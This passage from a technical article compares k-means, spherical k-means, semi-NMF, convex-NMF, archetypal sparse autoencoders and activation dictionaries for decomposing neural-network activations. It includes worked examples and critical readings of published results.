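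If x has no positive inner product with any basis vector, its code is zero and its approximation is the zero vector. K-means, by contrast, assigns every point to its nearest centroid. Points in opposite directions need separate basis vectors. For the one-dimensional data 3 and −2, a single basis vector can reproduce 3 or −2, but not both.

Pompili and colleagues assign each point to the basis vector with which it has the largest squared inner product. For nonnegative data, this is the same as choosing the largest inner product, but for mixed-sign data the two rules can differ. If a point has inner products of −5 and 1 with two basis vectors, the squared rule selects the first, even though the point should go to the second because the best nonnegative weight on the first is zero.

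A ReLU latent also computes max(0, fᵀx) when its encoder weights equal its decoder direction f and its biases are zero. A sparse autoencoder with one active latent per input likewise produces codes with one nonzero entry.

Fernsel and Maaß also add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the weights. For a basis vector of length one, the best weight becomes max(0, fᵀx − λ/2). A point therefore gets a zero code if none of its inner products with the basis vectors exceeds λ/2, which can happen even when all the data are nonnegative.

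### The best direction for a cluster

With the codes fixed, the least-squares formula gives the basis vector of cluster k as

fₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ gᵢₖ².

If all the nonzero weights are 1, this is the centroid. Otherwise fₖ points in the direction of a weighted mean, in which points with larger weights count for more. The weights themselves depend on the direction, so the best f of length one for a cluster must satisfy

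f ∝ Σ max(0, fᵀx) x,

where the sum runs over the points in the cluster and ∝ means "is a positive multiple of". We can look for a solution by starting from some f, computing the weights, taking the weighted sum, scaling it to length one and repeating. The quantity to maximize, Σ max(0, fᵀx)², is a convex function of f, which ensures that no repetition can lower it. Alternating these updates with the assignment rule gives a version of Lloyd's algorithm for directions.

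If every inner product in the cluster is positive, the sum becomes XₖXₖᵀf, so f is an eigenvector of XₖXₖᵀ. The best choice is the leading eigenvector, which is also the leading left singular vector of Xₖ. Pompili and colleagues use this vector as their update, since a nonnegative cluster always has a nonnegative leading singular vector. When the data have mixed signs, the leading singular vector may have positive inner products with some points and negative ones with others, so it may not be the best direction for nonnegative weights.

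We can now determine when f points in the same direction as the centroid c. Let S be the covariance matrix of the cluster, which describes how its points spread around c. Then

XₖXₖᵀ / nₖ = ccᵀ + S.

If the spread is equal in all directions, S = s²I for some number s. The matrix ccᵀ + S then multiplies c by ‖c‖² + s² and any vector perpendicular to c by only s². The leading eigenvector therefore points along the centroid if all the inner products are positive.

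Equal spread is sufficient but not necessary for f to align with c. The two also align if c lies along a principal axis of the spread and the variance along every other principal axis is less than ‖c‖² plus the variance along c. If c does not lie along a principal axis, f tilts away from c.

The k-means example from the previous section contains both cases. Cluster B consists of (−3, 1), (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), which lie on a line perpendicular to their centroid, (−2, 2). All three have the same inner product with the centroid, so their weights are equal and f points along the centroid. The error for this cluster is 4, as in k-means.

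In cluster A, with points (2, −1), (4, −1) and (3, −4), the variance is 2 vertically and 0.67 horizontally. The point (3, −4) is farthest from the origin and gets the largest weight, 4.79, compared with 2.20 for (2, −1) and 3.81 for (4, −1). The centroid is (3, −2), but the weighted mean is (3.15, −2.33). The weighting tilts f by about 2.8° and reduces the cluster's error from 8 to 4.68. The total error over both clusters is 8.68, compared with 12 for k-means.

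A large spread can turn f away from the centroid. The points (1, 5) and (1, −5) have their centroid at (1, 0). Setting f to the centroid gives both points a weight of 1 and leaves an error of 50. Pointing f at (1, 5) and giving the other point a zero code reduces the error to 26, and pointing it at (1, −5) works equally well. The direction of f then reflects only one of the two points, whereas k-means would average both.

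### Spherical k-means

Spherical k-means is an older method for clustering by direction. It scales every data point and cluster representative to length one, then minimizes the same sum of squared distances as k-means. If θ is the angle between a point and its representative, their squared distance after scaling is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the method maximizes the sum of the cosines. Orthogonal semi-NMF instead maximizes the sum of ‖x‖² cos²θ over the points with θ below 90°. Pompili and colleagues call the nonnegative case a weighted variant of spherical k-means, because points with larger norms count more.

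Even if all the points have the same length, the two objectives differ, since spherical k-means adds up cosines and orthogonal semi-NMF adds up their squares. The equal-length case is relevant to activations because Gao and colleagues scale each activation vector to length one before training their autoencoders. Spherical k-means also assigns every point to a cluster, even if the point is more than 90° from every representative. Orthogonal semi-NMF would give such a point a zero code.

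The best representative in spherical k-means is the sum of the cluster's scaled points, itself scaled to length one. The directions from k-means and orthogonal semi-NMF are also sums of the scaled points x/‖x‖, but with different weights. For cluster A they compare as follows:

| Method | Weight of each scaled point | Direction for cluster A |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical k-means | 1 | 31.2° below horizontal |
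| k-means (direction of the centroid) | ‖x‖ | 33.7° below horizontal |
| Orthogonal semi-NMF | ‖x‖² cos θ | 36.5° below horizontal |

The longest point, (3, −4), is also the one furthest below the horizontal, so the direction moves down as length gains influence.

Pompili and colleagues recommend choosing a method by asking two questions. The first is whether a point's length should affect which cluster it joins. If two documents cover the same topic but one is longer, their word counts are roughly multiples of each other, so a method based on direction is more suitable than k-means. The second is whether longer points are more reliable. If the noise has the same size for every point, it changes the direction of long points less, so orthogonal NMF is preferable to spherical k-means because it gives those points more influence.

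They tested this on artificial data that meet both conditions. Each data set had 450 points in ten dimensions, divided into six clusters of 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 points. They drew a random nonnegative vector for each cluster and multiplied it by a random number between 0 and 1 to make each point. They then added Gaussian noise of a fixed size and set any negative entries to zero. For each noise level from 0 to 1, they generated ten data sets and measured the share of points placed in the right cluster. Orthogonal NMF was more accurate than both k-means and spherical k-means.

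This result supports the recommendation for data of this kind, but it does not show whether the advantage comes from the objective or the algorithm. Pompili and colleagues ran k-means and spherical k-means from random starting points, while their algorithm for orthogonal NMF started from the singular vectors of the data. They also tried a Lloyd-style algorithm for orthogonal NMF, which alternates between assigning points and updating directions, but it generally failed to find a good clustering of the same artificial data. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the better starting point.

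On twelve collections of text documents, no method was consistently best. Spherical k-means had the highest average accuracy, or tied for it, on seven. Ordinary k-means was best on only one, called classic, by 0.1 percentage points. Four of the collections show how much the results varied:

| Collection | k-means | Spherical k-means | Orthogonal NMF, Lloyd-style | Orthogonal NMF, started from singular vectors |
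|---|---|---|---|---|
| classic | 58.9% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| reviews | 43.6% | 68.7% | 63.7% | 51.0% |
| la1 | 35.0% | 48.0% | 50.2% | 65.8% |
| tr45 | 27.9% | 54.2% | 41.4% | 35.9% |

Pompili and colleagues give two reasons why orthogonal NMF does not suit documents especially well. Squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise, which is unrealistic for word counts that are mostly zero, and allowing only one nonzero entry per code assumes that each document covers a single topic.

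Clustering by direction also requires the directions to differ. In *Low-Rank Dependence Decomposition via Accelerated Symmetric Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Ghita, Desai and colleagues (2026) applied spherical k-means to the rows of large matrices that record how strongly pairs of variables depend on each other, such as those used to estimate financial risk. When the rows formed groups by angle, spherical k-means took less computation than a factorization with overlapping codes. But they prove that it fails as a single common factor increasingly dominates the matrix, because the rows then all point in nearly the same direction.

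Activations with a large shared component would cause the same problem. Subtracting the mean first would remove that component but also move the origin from which the method measures angles, so the clusters could change.

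## Semi-NMF without orthogonality: close to principal component analysis

Without the condition GᵀG = I, a point can have positive weights on several basis vectors at once, and the only remaining constraint is G ≥ 0. This constraint is weak, since the lowest semi-NMF error with K basis vectors is at most that of an SVD with K − 1 terms.

### The order of the errors

At equal K, the lowest possible errors satisfy

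SVD ≤ semi-NMF ≤ orthogonal semi-NMF ≤ k-means.

This holds because each method is a relaxation of the ones to its right.

The table below gives the lowest errors for the six points of our k-means example. The last column is for the same points with their mean, (0.5, 0), subtracted.

| Method | Basis vectors | Error, original points | Error, centred points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Semi-NMF | 2 | 2.49 | 3.96 |
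| Orthogonal semi-NMF | 2 | 8.68 | 8.26 |
| SVD | 1 | 8.96 | 8.35 |
| k-means | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Two basis vectors with nonnegative weights can reproduce every point in the wedge between them. The wedge is always narrower than 180°, and the six points surround the origin, so some points must fall outside it. For the original points, the best wedges are almost 180° wide and leave out only (3, −4) and (−3, 1). The error approaches 2.49 as the wedge widens but never reaches it, because at exactly 180° the two vectors are opposite and can only reproduce points on a line. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give a similar example in which no best solution exists, though they expect such cases to be rare.

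### Replacing signed codes with nonnegative ones

One extra basis vector is enough to turn any signed codes into nonnegative ones. Suppose an SVD with K − 1 terms approximates X by UV, where the columns of U are u₁, …, u_{K−1} and each column of V holds the signed weights of one data point. We can convert it as follows:

1. For each point i, let cᵢ be the size of its most negative weight, or zero if it has no negative weights.
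2. Add cᵢ to all K − 1 weights of the point, so that none of them is negative.
3. Add the basis vector −(u₁ + … + u_{K−1}) and give it the weight cᵢ.

Step 2 changes the approximation of point i by cᵢ(u₁ + … + u_{K−1}), and step 3 subtracts the same amount. If c is the row of all the cᵢ and 1 is a column of ones, then

UV = U(V + 1c) + (−U1)c.

For example, a point with weights 2 and −3 has cᵢ = 3, so its new code is (5, 0, 3). The approximation is the same as before, since 5u₁ − 3(u₁ + u₂) = 2u₁ − 3u₂.

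The result is a semi-NMF with K basis vectors and the same error as the SVD with K − 1 terms. The lowest semi-NMF error therefore lies between the SVD errors for K and K − 1 terms. These two errors differ by σ_K², the square of the K-th singular value, so requiring nonnegative codes increases the error by at most that much. Gillis and Kumar say in their abstract that the semi-NMF error is smaller than the SVD error with K − 1 terms, but they prove only that it is no larger. The two are equal when the data span only K − 1 dimensions, because both are then zero.

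In the plane, three vectors 120° apart surround the origin, so their nonnegative combinations reach every point. In p dimensions, p + 1 vectors are enough. Nonnegativity therefore no longer restricts the fit of a sparse autoencoder once K exceeds p.

Semi-NMF doesn't always need the extra vector. Gillis and Kumar define the semi-nonnegative rank of a matrix as the smallest number of basis vectors that reproduce it exactly with nonnegative weights. They prove that this rank is either equal to the ordinary rank or one greater. The two are equal if and only if some vector has a positive inner product with every nonzero column. In that case, all the nonzero columns lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, so a wide enough cone with one edge per basis vector contains them all.

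Semi-NMF with K vectors therefore matches the SVD with K terms if the truncated SVD meets this condition. The condition almost always holds for nonnegative data, and Gillis and Kumar question whether semi-NMF makes sense for such data, since a simple transformation of the SVD gives the best answer. The condition would also hold for activations with a large enough shared component.

Centred data never meet this condition, because their inner products with any z sum to zero, even after truncating the SVD. When the condition fails, finding the best semi-NMF can be much harder, because the problem is NP-hard for general mixed-sign data even with a single basis vector.

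### Why k-means cannot reach the same error

By Ding and He's bound, the k-means error with K clusters is at least the error of PCA with K − 1 components, which for centred data is the same as an SVD with K − 1 terms. The construction above therefore gives, for centred data,

semi-NMF with K vectors ≤ PCA with K − 1 components ≤ k-means with K clusters.

Even in the best subspace of K − 1 dimensions, k-means has to replace each point with one of K centroids, while semi-NMF can reproduce the point's full projection onto the subspace. Relaxing the codes from one-hot to nonnegative therefore removes the restriction that made the method a form of clustering.

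Orthogonal semi-NMF has no fixed place in this chain. With K = 2, it fits at least as well as one principal component u, because it can use u and −u as basis vectors and give each point a weight on the one with the right sign. With K = 3, it can fit worse than two components. If many points are spaced evenly around a circle, two components reproduce them exactly, but orthogonal semi-NMF does not, because it must represent each point as a multiple of one of only three basis vectors.

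### How close semi-NMF comes to SVD in practice

Gillis and Kumar measured the gap on Ionosphere, which has 351 points of 34 numbers each, and Waveform, which has 5,000 points of 22 numbers each. Both datasets contain positive and negative values. They tried four ways of choosing the starting codes and ran up to 100 iterations from each. The table gives the smallest amount by which ‖X − FGᵀ‖ exceeded its value for the SVD with the same K.

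| Dataset | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.15% | 0.29% | 0% |
| Waveform | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting point can affect the error more than the constraint does. On 2,429 face images with K = 49, a start computed from the SVD gave the same error as the SVD. After 100 iterations, the error was still above the SVD's by an average of 6.0% in runs started from k-means labels and 1.6% in runs started from random codes.

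Ding and colleagues show the same closeness in an example with seven five-dimensional points and K = 2. The residual is 0.27940 for SVD and 0.27944 for semi-NMF, compared with 0.30877 for convex-NMF, a variant whose basis vectors are built from the data. The SVD codes they print all lie within an angle of about 132°, so they meet the condition for an exact match. The lowest possible semi-NMF residual therefore equals the SVD residual, and the small difference arises because the algorithm stopped before reaching the best solution.

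In this example k-means puts the first three points in one cluster and the last four in the other. Semi-NMF gives these codes:

| Point | k-means cluster | Weight on f₁ | Weight on f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 2 | first | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 3 | first | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 4 | second | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 5 | second | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 6 | second | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 7 | second | 0.84 | 1.16 |

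Assigning each point to the basis vector on which it has the largest weight gives the same clusters as k-means. However, none of the 14 weights is zero, and the assignment depends on the scale of the basis vectors. If we multiply every weight on f₁ by 1.4 and divide f₁ by 1.4, the approximation stays the same, but points 4 and 7 move to the first cluster.

The semi-NMF basis vectors are not close to the centroids. Ding and colleagues scale all the vectors to length one and report a distance of 0.53 between the matrix of basis vectors and the matrix of centroids. However, their printed centroids do not match their printed data. For example, the fourth entry of the first centroid should be 0.56, not 0.46. Recomputing both centroids from the printed data increases the distance to 0.61, so the error does not explain the distance between the basis vectors and the centroids.

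### Clustering accuracy on seven datasets

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the codes recover known classes. They ran each method ten times on seven datasets and averaged the results. The first five datasets in the table below are nonnegative and consist of documents or computer log messages. The other two, Ionosphere and Wave, have mixed signs.

Accuracy again depends on how clusters are matched to classes, and here we use the matching that gives the highest accuracy. A weight counts as zero if it is below a thousandth of the average weight in its column of G. The table's last column gives the average cosine between pairs of columns of G, which would be 0 if the columns were orthogonal.

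| Dataset | Points | Classes | k-means accuracy | Semi-NMF accuracy | Nonzero weights | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 2,900 | 10 | 44.5% | 48.7% | 97.2% | 0.66 |
| URCS | 476 | 4 | 42.5% | 56.3% | 96.9% | 0.55 |
| WebKB4 | 4,199 | 4 | 38.9% | 43.8% | 99.9% | 0.78 |
| Log | 1,367 | 9 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 91.0% | 0.59 |
| WebAce | 2,340 | 20 | 40.0% | 41.6% | 95.4% | 0.73 |
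| Ionosphere | 351 | 2 | 42.2% | 59.5% | 81.8% | 0.91 |
| Wave | 5,000 | 2 | 50.2% | 59.0% | 97.5% | 0.55 |

Semi-NMF is more accurate than k-means on all seven datasets, but the Ionosphere comparison is unreliable. With two clusters and two classes, the best matching of clusters to classes always labels at least half the points correctly, so the k-means accuracy of 42.2% is impossible. If the clusters were matched the wrong way round, the k-means accuracy would be 57.8%, and most of semi-NMF's advantage on Ionosphere would disappear. The paper's text also gives a different semi-NMF accuracy for this dataset, 72.9%. On the other six datasets, the advantage ranges from 1.6 percentage points on WebAce to 13.8 on URCS.

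A lower reconstruction error does not explain these gains. Ordinary NMF was more accurate than semi-NMF on four of the five nonnegative datasets, even though its extra constraint on F means its best possible error is never lower than semi-NMF's. On WebAce, NMF's accuracy was 47.6%, six points higher than semi-NMF's.

### Two parallel rods

Semi-NMF can find better clusters than k-means even when its basis vectors are not cluster centres, because accuracy depends only on the codes. Ding and colleagues attribute the gains to flexibility, since k-means fits roughly spherical clusters. They demonstrate this with 200 points in two parallel rods in three-dimensional space. Each rod is 1 long and 0.1 thick, and their axes are 0.3 apart. K-means clustered the points poorly, while ordinary NMF mostly separated the rods. The points that NMF misplaced had nearly equal weights on the two basis vectors.

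The k-means objective is lower for the wrong grouping. If we assume the points fill the rods evenly and ignore the rods' thickness, one cluster per rod gives an average squared distance to the centroid of 1/12, or about 0.083, all from variation along the rod. Cutting both rods across the middle reduces this variation to about 0.021 but adds 0.15², or about 0.023, for the distance between the rods. The total is about 0.043, roughly half as much, so even a perfect k-means algorithm would cut the rods in half.

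A two-dimensional version of the example shows how a factorization can separate the two rods. Both rods run from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, one at height 0.1 and the other at height 0.4. The vectors (1.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), each at the end of one rod, reproduce every point exactly with nonnegative weights. Points on the lower rod have their larger weight on (1.5, 0.1), and points on the upper rod have theirs on (0.5, 0.4). The larger weight therefore identifies the rod, even though the rods' centroids are at (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.4).

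The method succeeds here partly because of where the origin is. Ding and colleagues scale each column of G to sum to 1 before comparing weights on the rods. In an exact factorization with K = 2, the boundary between the clusters is then the line through the origin and the mean of the data, because the scaled codes add up to (1, 1), so the code for the sum of all the points has equal entries. In the flat example, the mean is (1, 0.25), and the line from the origin through it passes between the rods.

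If we move both rods left by 1 and up by 0.9, they run from x = −0.5 to x = 0.5 at heights 1 and 1.3. Two basis vectors still reproduce them exactly, but the boundary is now vertical and cuts both rods in half, as k-means does. K-means gives the same grouping before and after the move.

Ding and colleagues saw a similar effect on real data. When they added a constant to every entry of Wave to make it nonnegative, the accuracy of semi-NMF fell from 59.0% to 50.3%, about the same as k-means. In *A deep matrix factorization method for learning attribute representations*, Trigeorgis, Bousmalis and colleagues (2015) describe semi-NMF as soft k-means and expect it to do better than k-means when clusters are not spherical. In the rod example, whether it does better depends on the choice of origin.

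### Nonnegative codes are not necessarily sparse

In the experiments on seven datasets, between 82% and almost 100% of the semi-NMF weights were nonzero. The columns of G were also far from orthogonal: the average cosine between them ranged from 0.55 to 0.91. For comparison, two long columns of independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

Some of this density comes from the algorithm. Multiplicative updates shrink a weight gradually instead of setting it to zero, so a weight approaching zero may still be above the threshold when the run ends. The objective also does not favour sparse codes. The conversion from K − 1 signed weights usually produces one zero per code, so with K = 100 a typical point would use 99 basis vectors. When the data lie on one side of a plane through the origin, the construction by Gillis and Kumar usually leaves even fewer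 zeros, only one per basis vector across the whole dataset.

Semi-NMF solutions are often not unique, so other solutions with the same error can be sparser. In the flat rods example, the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduce every point exactly, with only positive weights. The vectors at the ends of the rods give each of the two end points a zero weight. Both solutions have zero error, so minimizing the error does not lead to the sparser one.

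Gillis and Kumar therefore suggest adding a sparsity constraint to improve clustering. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the multiple meanings that a single neuron can carry, adds an L1 penalty to the codes when it uses semi-NMF as a baseline. The activations in that experiment are nonnegative, and K is eight times their dimension. Without the penalty, semi-NMF could reproduce the activations exactly by giving each neuron its own basis vector, weighted by the neuron's activation, without separating any of the neuron's meanings.

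Shafran and colleagues instead make the basis vectors sparse. They keep only the entries of each vector with the largest absolute values, so that each feature involves a small group of neurons. With this extra constraint on F, the error is no longer guaranteed to be close to that of the SVD. The constraint also does not limit how many features a token can use.

Their features can still be interpretable. For each feature, a language model described the concept shared by the tokens with the largest weights, then wrote five sentences that expressed it and five neutral ones. In the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 layers they tested, more than 75% of the features matched activations from the concept sentences more closely than those from the neutral sentences. Amplifying the features also steered the models' text towards the concept more effectively than sparse autoencoder latents did. Barez and colleagues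 likewise describe semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but note that few systematic comparisons exist at large scale.

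## Basis vectors built from the data

Orthogonality keeps semi-NMF close to clustering by restricting the codes. Ding and colleagues' convex-NMF instead restricts the basis vectors, requiring each one to be a weighted average of data points, as a centroid is. Researchers have since applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders.

### Convex-NMF

Convex-NMF sets F = XW, where W has n rows, K columns and no negative entries. The approximation becomes

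X ≈ XWGᵀ, with W ≥ 0 and G ≥ 0.

Column k of W lists how much each data point contributes to fₖ. Ideally the column sums to 1, so that fₖ is a weighted average, or convex combination, of the data. Scaling the column to meet this requirement doesn't change the approximation, because the matching column of G can be rescaled to compensate.

K-means is the case in which G is one-hot and column k of W puts a weight of 1/nₖ on each of the nₖ points in cluster k and zero on the others. Türkmen writes k-means in this form. In the six-point example, the column of W for cluster A is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). Convex-NMF could weight the three points unequally or include points from cluster B.

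Orthogonal semi-NMF is another special case. Its best basis vectors are F = XG, so W = G. The lowest possible errors therefore satisfy

semi-NMF ≤ convex-NMF ≤ orthogonal semi-NMF ≤ k-means.

The algorithm starts from k-means clusters and alternates multiplicative updates of W and G. These updates use the inner product of every pair of data points. A million tokens would require a matrix with a trillion entries, so the original algorithm is impractical for activation data.

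### How centroid-like the results are

In a seven-point example, Ding and colleagues report a distance between the basis vectors and the cluster centroids of 0.08 for convex-NMF and 0.53 for semi-NMF, though recomputing the centroids from the printed data gives 0.18 and 0.61. The convex-NMF codes are also close to one-entry codes, since every point has a weight of at least 0.27 on its own cluster's basis vector and at most 0.06 on the other. In four random two-dimensional datasets with three clusters each, the convex-NMF vectors almost always lay inside the clusters, while the semi-NMF vectors tended to lie far from the centroids.

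On the seven larger datasets, convex-NMF gave these results:

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy | Nonzero weights | Average cosine between columns of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 10 | 47.9% | 61.5% | 0.20 |
| URCS | 4 | 53.4% | 64.5% | 0.19 |
| WebKB4 | 4 | 43.6% | 59.8% | 0.11 |
| Log | 9 | 72.6% | 50.7% | 0.48 |
| WebAce | 20 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 0.51 |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 54.7% | 49.9% | 0.16 |
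| Wave | 2 | 57.4% | 48.6% | 0.28 |

Convex-NMF's codes are sparser than semi-NMF's dense codes, and the columns of G are closer to orthogonal on every dataset. If each code had only one nonzero entry, at most 1/K of the weights would be nonzero, which is 50% for two clusters and 5% for twenty. Convex-NMF comes close to this on Ionosphere and Wave, but a typical WebAce document still uses about 13 of the 20 basis vectors. Convex-NMF was less accurate than semi-NMF on all seven datasets, by 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

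### The argument for sparsity

Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect sparse factors. They use the SVD of X to write the convex-NMF error as

Σₖ σₖ²‖vₖᵀ(I − WGᵀ)‖²,

where the σₖ are the singular values and the vₖ are the right singular vectors. If all n singular values were equal, minimizing this sum would mean minimizing ‖I − WGᵀ‖². Their Lemma 9 states that the solution is then W = G, with K columns of the identity matrix as its columns. These are the sparsest possible factors of rank K. They conclude that convex-NMF tends towards sparse solutions, especially when the singular values decrease slowly.

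This argument is heuristic. For K < n, the solution in the lemma is not unique, because any K nonnegative unit vectors with no overlapping nonzero entries do equally well. The codes still have at most one nonzero entry, but W can spread its weight over many points. More importantly, X has at most p nonzero singular values, so they cannot all be equal and positive when there are more data points than dimensions. With a million GPT-2 small activations, at least 999,232 singular values are zero, and the error does not constrain WGᵀ in those directions.

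Their second argument is based on parameter counts. Convex-NMF has 2Kn parameters, while semi-NMF has Kp + Kn, which is fewer when n > p. Since convex-NMF is a special case of semi-NMF, they infer that some of its parameters must be zero. But the extra parameters could be redundant instead. If the data are centred, the columns of X sum to the zero vector, so adding the same positive number to every entry in a column of W leaves XW unchanged. Any solution can then be rewritten with no zeros in W.

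The same step shows that, for centred data, convex-NMF can use the best semi-NMF basis vectors. These are combinations of data points, possibly with negative weights, and adding a large enough constant to every weight makes all the weights nonnegative without changing the vectors. The two methods therefore have the same lowest error, and the convex-NMF constraint does nothing to keep the basis vectors near centroids.

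More generally, when the data surround the origin, as the six points do, the constraint excludes no direction within their span. The direction (1, 1) is far from both clusters, but weighting (4, −1) by 4/9 and (−1, 3) by 5/9 produces (1.22, 1.22). In such cases, any closeness between the basis vectors and the centroids has to come from where the algorithm starts and stops.

### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

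Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn different decoder directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Archetypal SAE* by making every decoder direction a weighted average of activations. They take the idea from archetypal analysis, a 1994 method in which each basis vector is a weighted average of data points and each data point is approximated by a weighted average of basis vectors. In an archetypal autoencoder the codes need not sum to 1, so its decoder has the same form as in convex-NMF. An ordinary encoder, such as TopK, computes the codes.

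With hundreds of millions of activations, W would be far too large to train. Fel and colleagues therefore proceed as follows:

1. Run k-means on the activations and keep 32,000 centroids.
2. Hold the centroids fixed and train W, so that each decoder direction is a weighted average of centroids.
3. After each update, set negative entries of W to zero and rescale the weights for each latent to sum to 1.
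4. In the relaxed version, add a trainable vector of limited length δ to each decoder direction, so that it can move slightly outside the averages.

Besides the clustering, this method requires a larger decoder during training. With 2,000 latents and 768-dimensional activations, W has 64 million entries, compared with 1.5 million in an ordinary decoder.

They tested the method mainly on image models. To measure stability, they matched the latents of two runs one to one and averaged the cosines between their decoder directions. They also measured how far each direction was from the nearest real activation, as one minus the cosine. The results below are for 2,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model from Meta:

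| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Distance from nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The relaxed archetypal autoencoder reconstructs almost as well as TopK and is much more stable. But semi-NMF is equally stable without any constraint on its basis vectors, so this table alone does not show that the constraint causes stability.

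Fel and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. If the data change by at most ε, the decoder changes by at most √K ε + 2√K‖X‖, where X is the data matrix with the smaller norm. For identical data the bound is still 2√K‖X‖, which any two sets of K averages satisfy because no average is longer than the longest data point. The theorem therefore does not imply that two runs will agree.

### Stability from a shared starting point

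*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes the stability to initialization. Every archetypal run starts with its decoder directions at the same k-means centroids, while ordinary autoencoders start from different random directions.

They separated the two factors by also starting an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the centroids. The distance in this table is one minus the average cosine similarity between matched latents, so lower values mean closer agreement between runs. The image data are DINOv2 activations on pictures of rabbits, and the text data are activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model.

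| Autoencoder | Distance, images | Explained variance, images | Distance, text | Explained variance, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, centroid start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Starting from the centroids made the runs agree more closely than the archetypal constraint did, and it worsened reconstruction much less. In another experiment on Pythia-160m, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal decoders different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each decoder direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. The constraint slowed convergence in this setting. They tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, and did not tune the settings, so the constraint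 might help elsewhere.

Measuring stability by cosine can also exaggerate agreement. If activations have a large shared component, their centroids all point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine between Pythia-160m centroids was 0.36 before subtracting the mean and 0.002 afterwards. Fel and colleagues report that they standardized the activations, which would remove this component, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

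Agreement between runs is more informative when the runs start independently. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and found a correlation of 0.90 between decoder agreement across seeds and recovery of the true directions. Their method optimizes each input's code separately during training and does not build decoder directions from data. On real image and language models, it raised decoder agreement by 17.6% over the average of six autoencoder designs. *Aligned Training* (2026) also improves agreement without building directions from data, by tying each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction.

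### Dictionaries of stored activations

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) uses individual activations as basis vectors without averaging them, so each column of W has a single nonzero entry. In k-means, each column of W instead gives weight to every point in a cluster, and each code has a single nonzero entry.

The method starts with a dictionary of a few common activations and goes through the training data once. It approximates each activation with the current dictionary, and if the squared error exceeds a threshold, it scales that activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error.

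Matching pursuit computes the codes. It finds the dictionary vector whose inner product with the activation is largest in absolute value, subtracts the activation's projection onto that vector, and repeats this on the remainder until it reaches the chosen L0. Weights can be negative, unlike in semi-NMF, though Leask and colleagues found that large negative weights were extremely rare in Llama 3.1 70B.

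The method's main advantage is that it needs less time and data. Building a dictionary for GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for a sparse autoencoder. The method needed about a million tokens instead of hundreds of millions, which allowed Leask and colleagues to apply it to Llama 3.1 405B. They assessed reconstruction by replacing a model's activations with the approximations and measuring how well the model still predicted text. On Pythia models, the dictionaries generally did better than ReLU autoencoders but worse than TopK autoencoders. On Gemma 2 2B, they did substantially worse than autoencoders.

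Each stored activation comes with the text and token that produced it, so researchers can compare dictionaries from different models by counting shared entries. For separately trained copies of the same GPT-2 model, 56–59% of the entries found in either dictionary were in both. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the figure was 46–47%.

These labels can mislead, because an activation reflects both its token and the surrounding text. One dictionary entry for Llama 3.1 70B came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. Its largest weights were on other text about helping students, so the context mattered more than the token.

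### Features that never occur alone

Choosing basis vectors from the data works best if every true feature occurs alone in at least one data point. Fel and colleagues call this the "pure-pixel" assumption. Activations are unlikely to satisfy it, since a token in Arabic, for example, also has a meaning and a position in the sentence. A feature that always occurs with others may lie outside the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the data points.

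Suppose there are 100 features with linearly independent directions a₁, …, a₁₀₀. Each input is the sum of two of these directions, and all 4,950 pairs occur. An additive description needs only 100 basis vectors, but convex-NMF needs 4,950 to reproduce the data exactly, because its basis vectors must be weighted averages of the inputs. With nonnegative weights, a₁ + a₂ can only be built from basis vectors that contain no other features, and the only such average is a₁ + a₂ itself. Each basis vector then represents a pair of features, as a k-means centroid would.

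Subtracting the mean removes this obstacle. Let ā be the average of the 100 feature directions, so the mean of the data is 2ā. The average of the 99 inputs that contain feature 1, minus 2ā, is 98/99 of a₁ − ā. The 100 vectors aₖ − ā are therefore available up to scale, and they reproduce every pair:

2ā + (a₁ − ā) + (a₂ − ā) = a₁ + a₂.

Averaging the inputs that contain a feature can thus isolate it, even if it never occurs alone. However, these groups of inputs overlap, since each input belongs to two of them, so k-means would not find them as clusters. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, no factorization could separate them.

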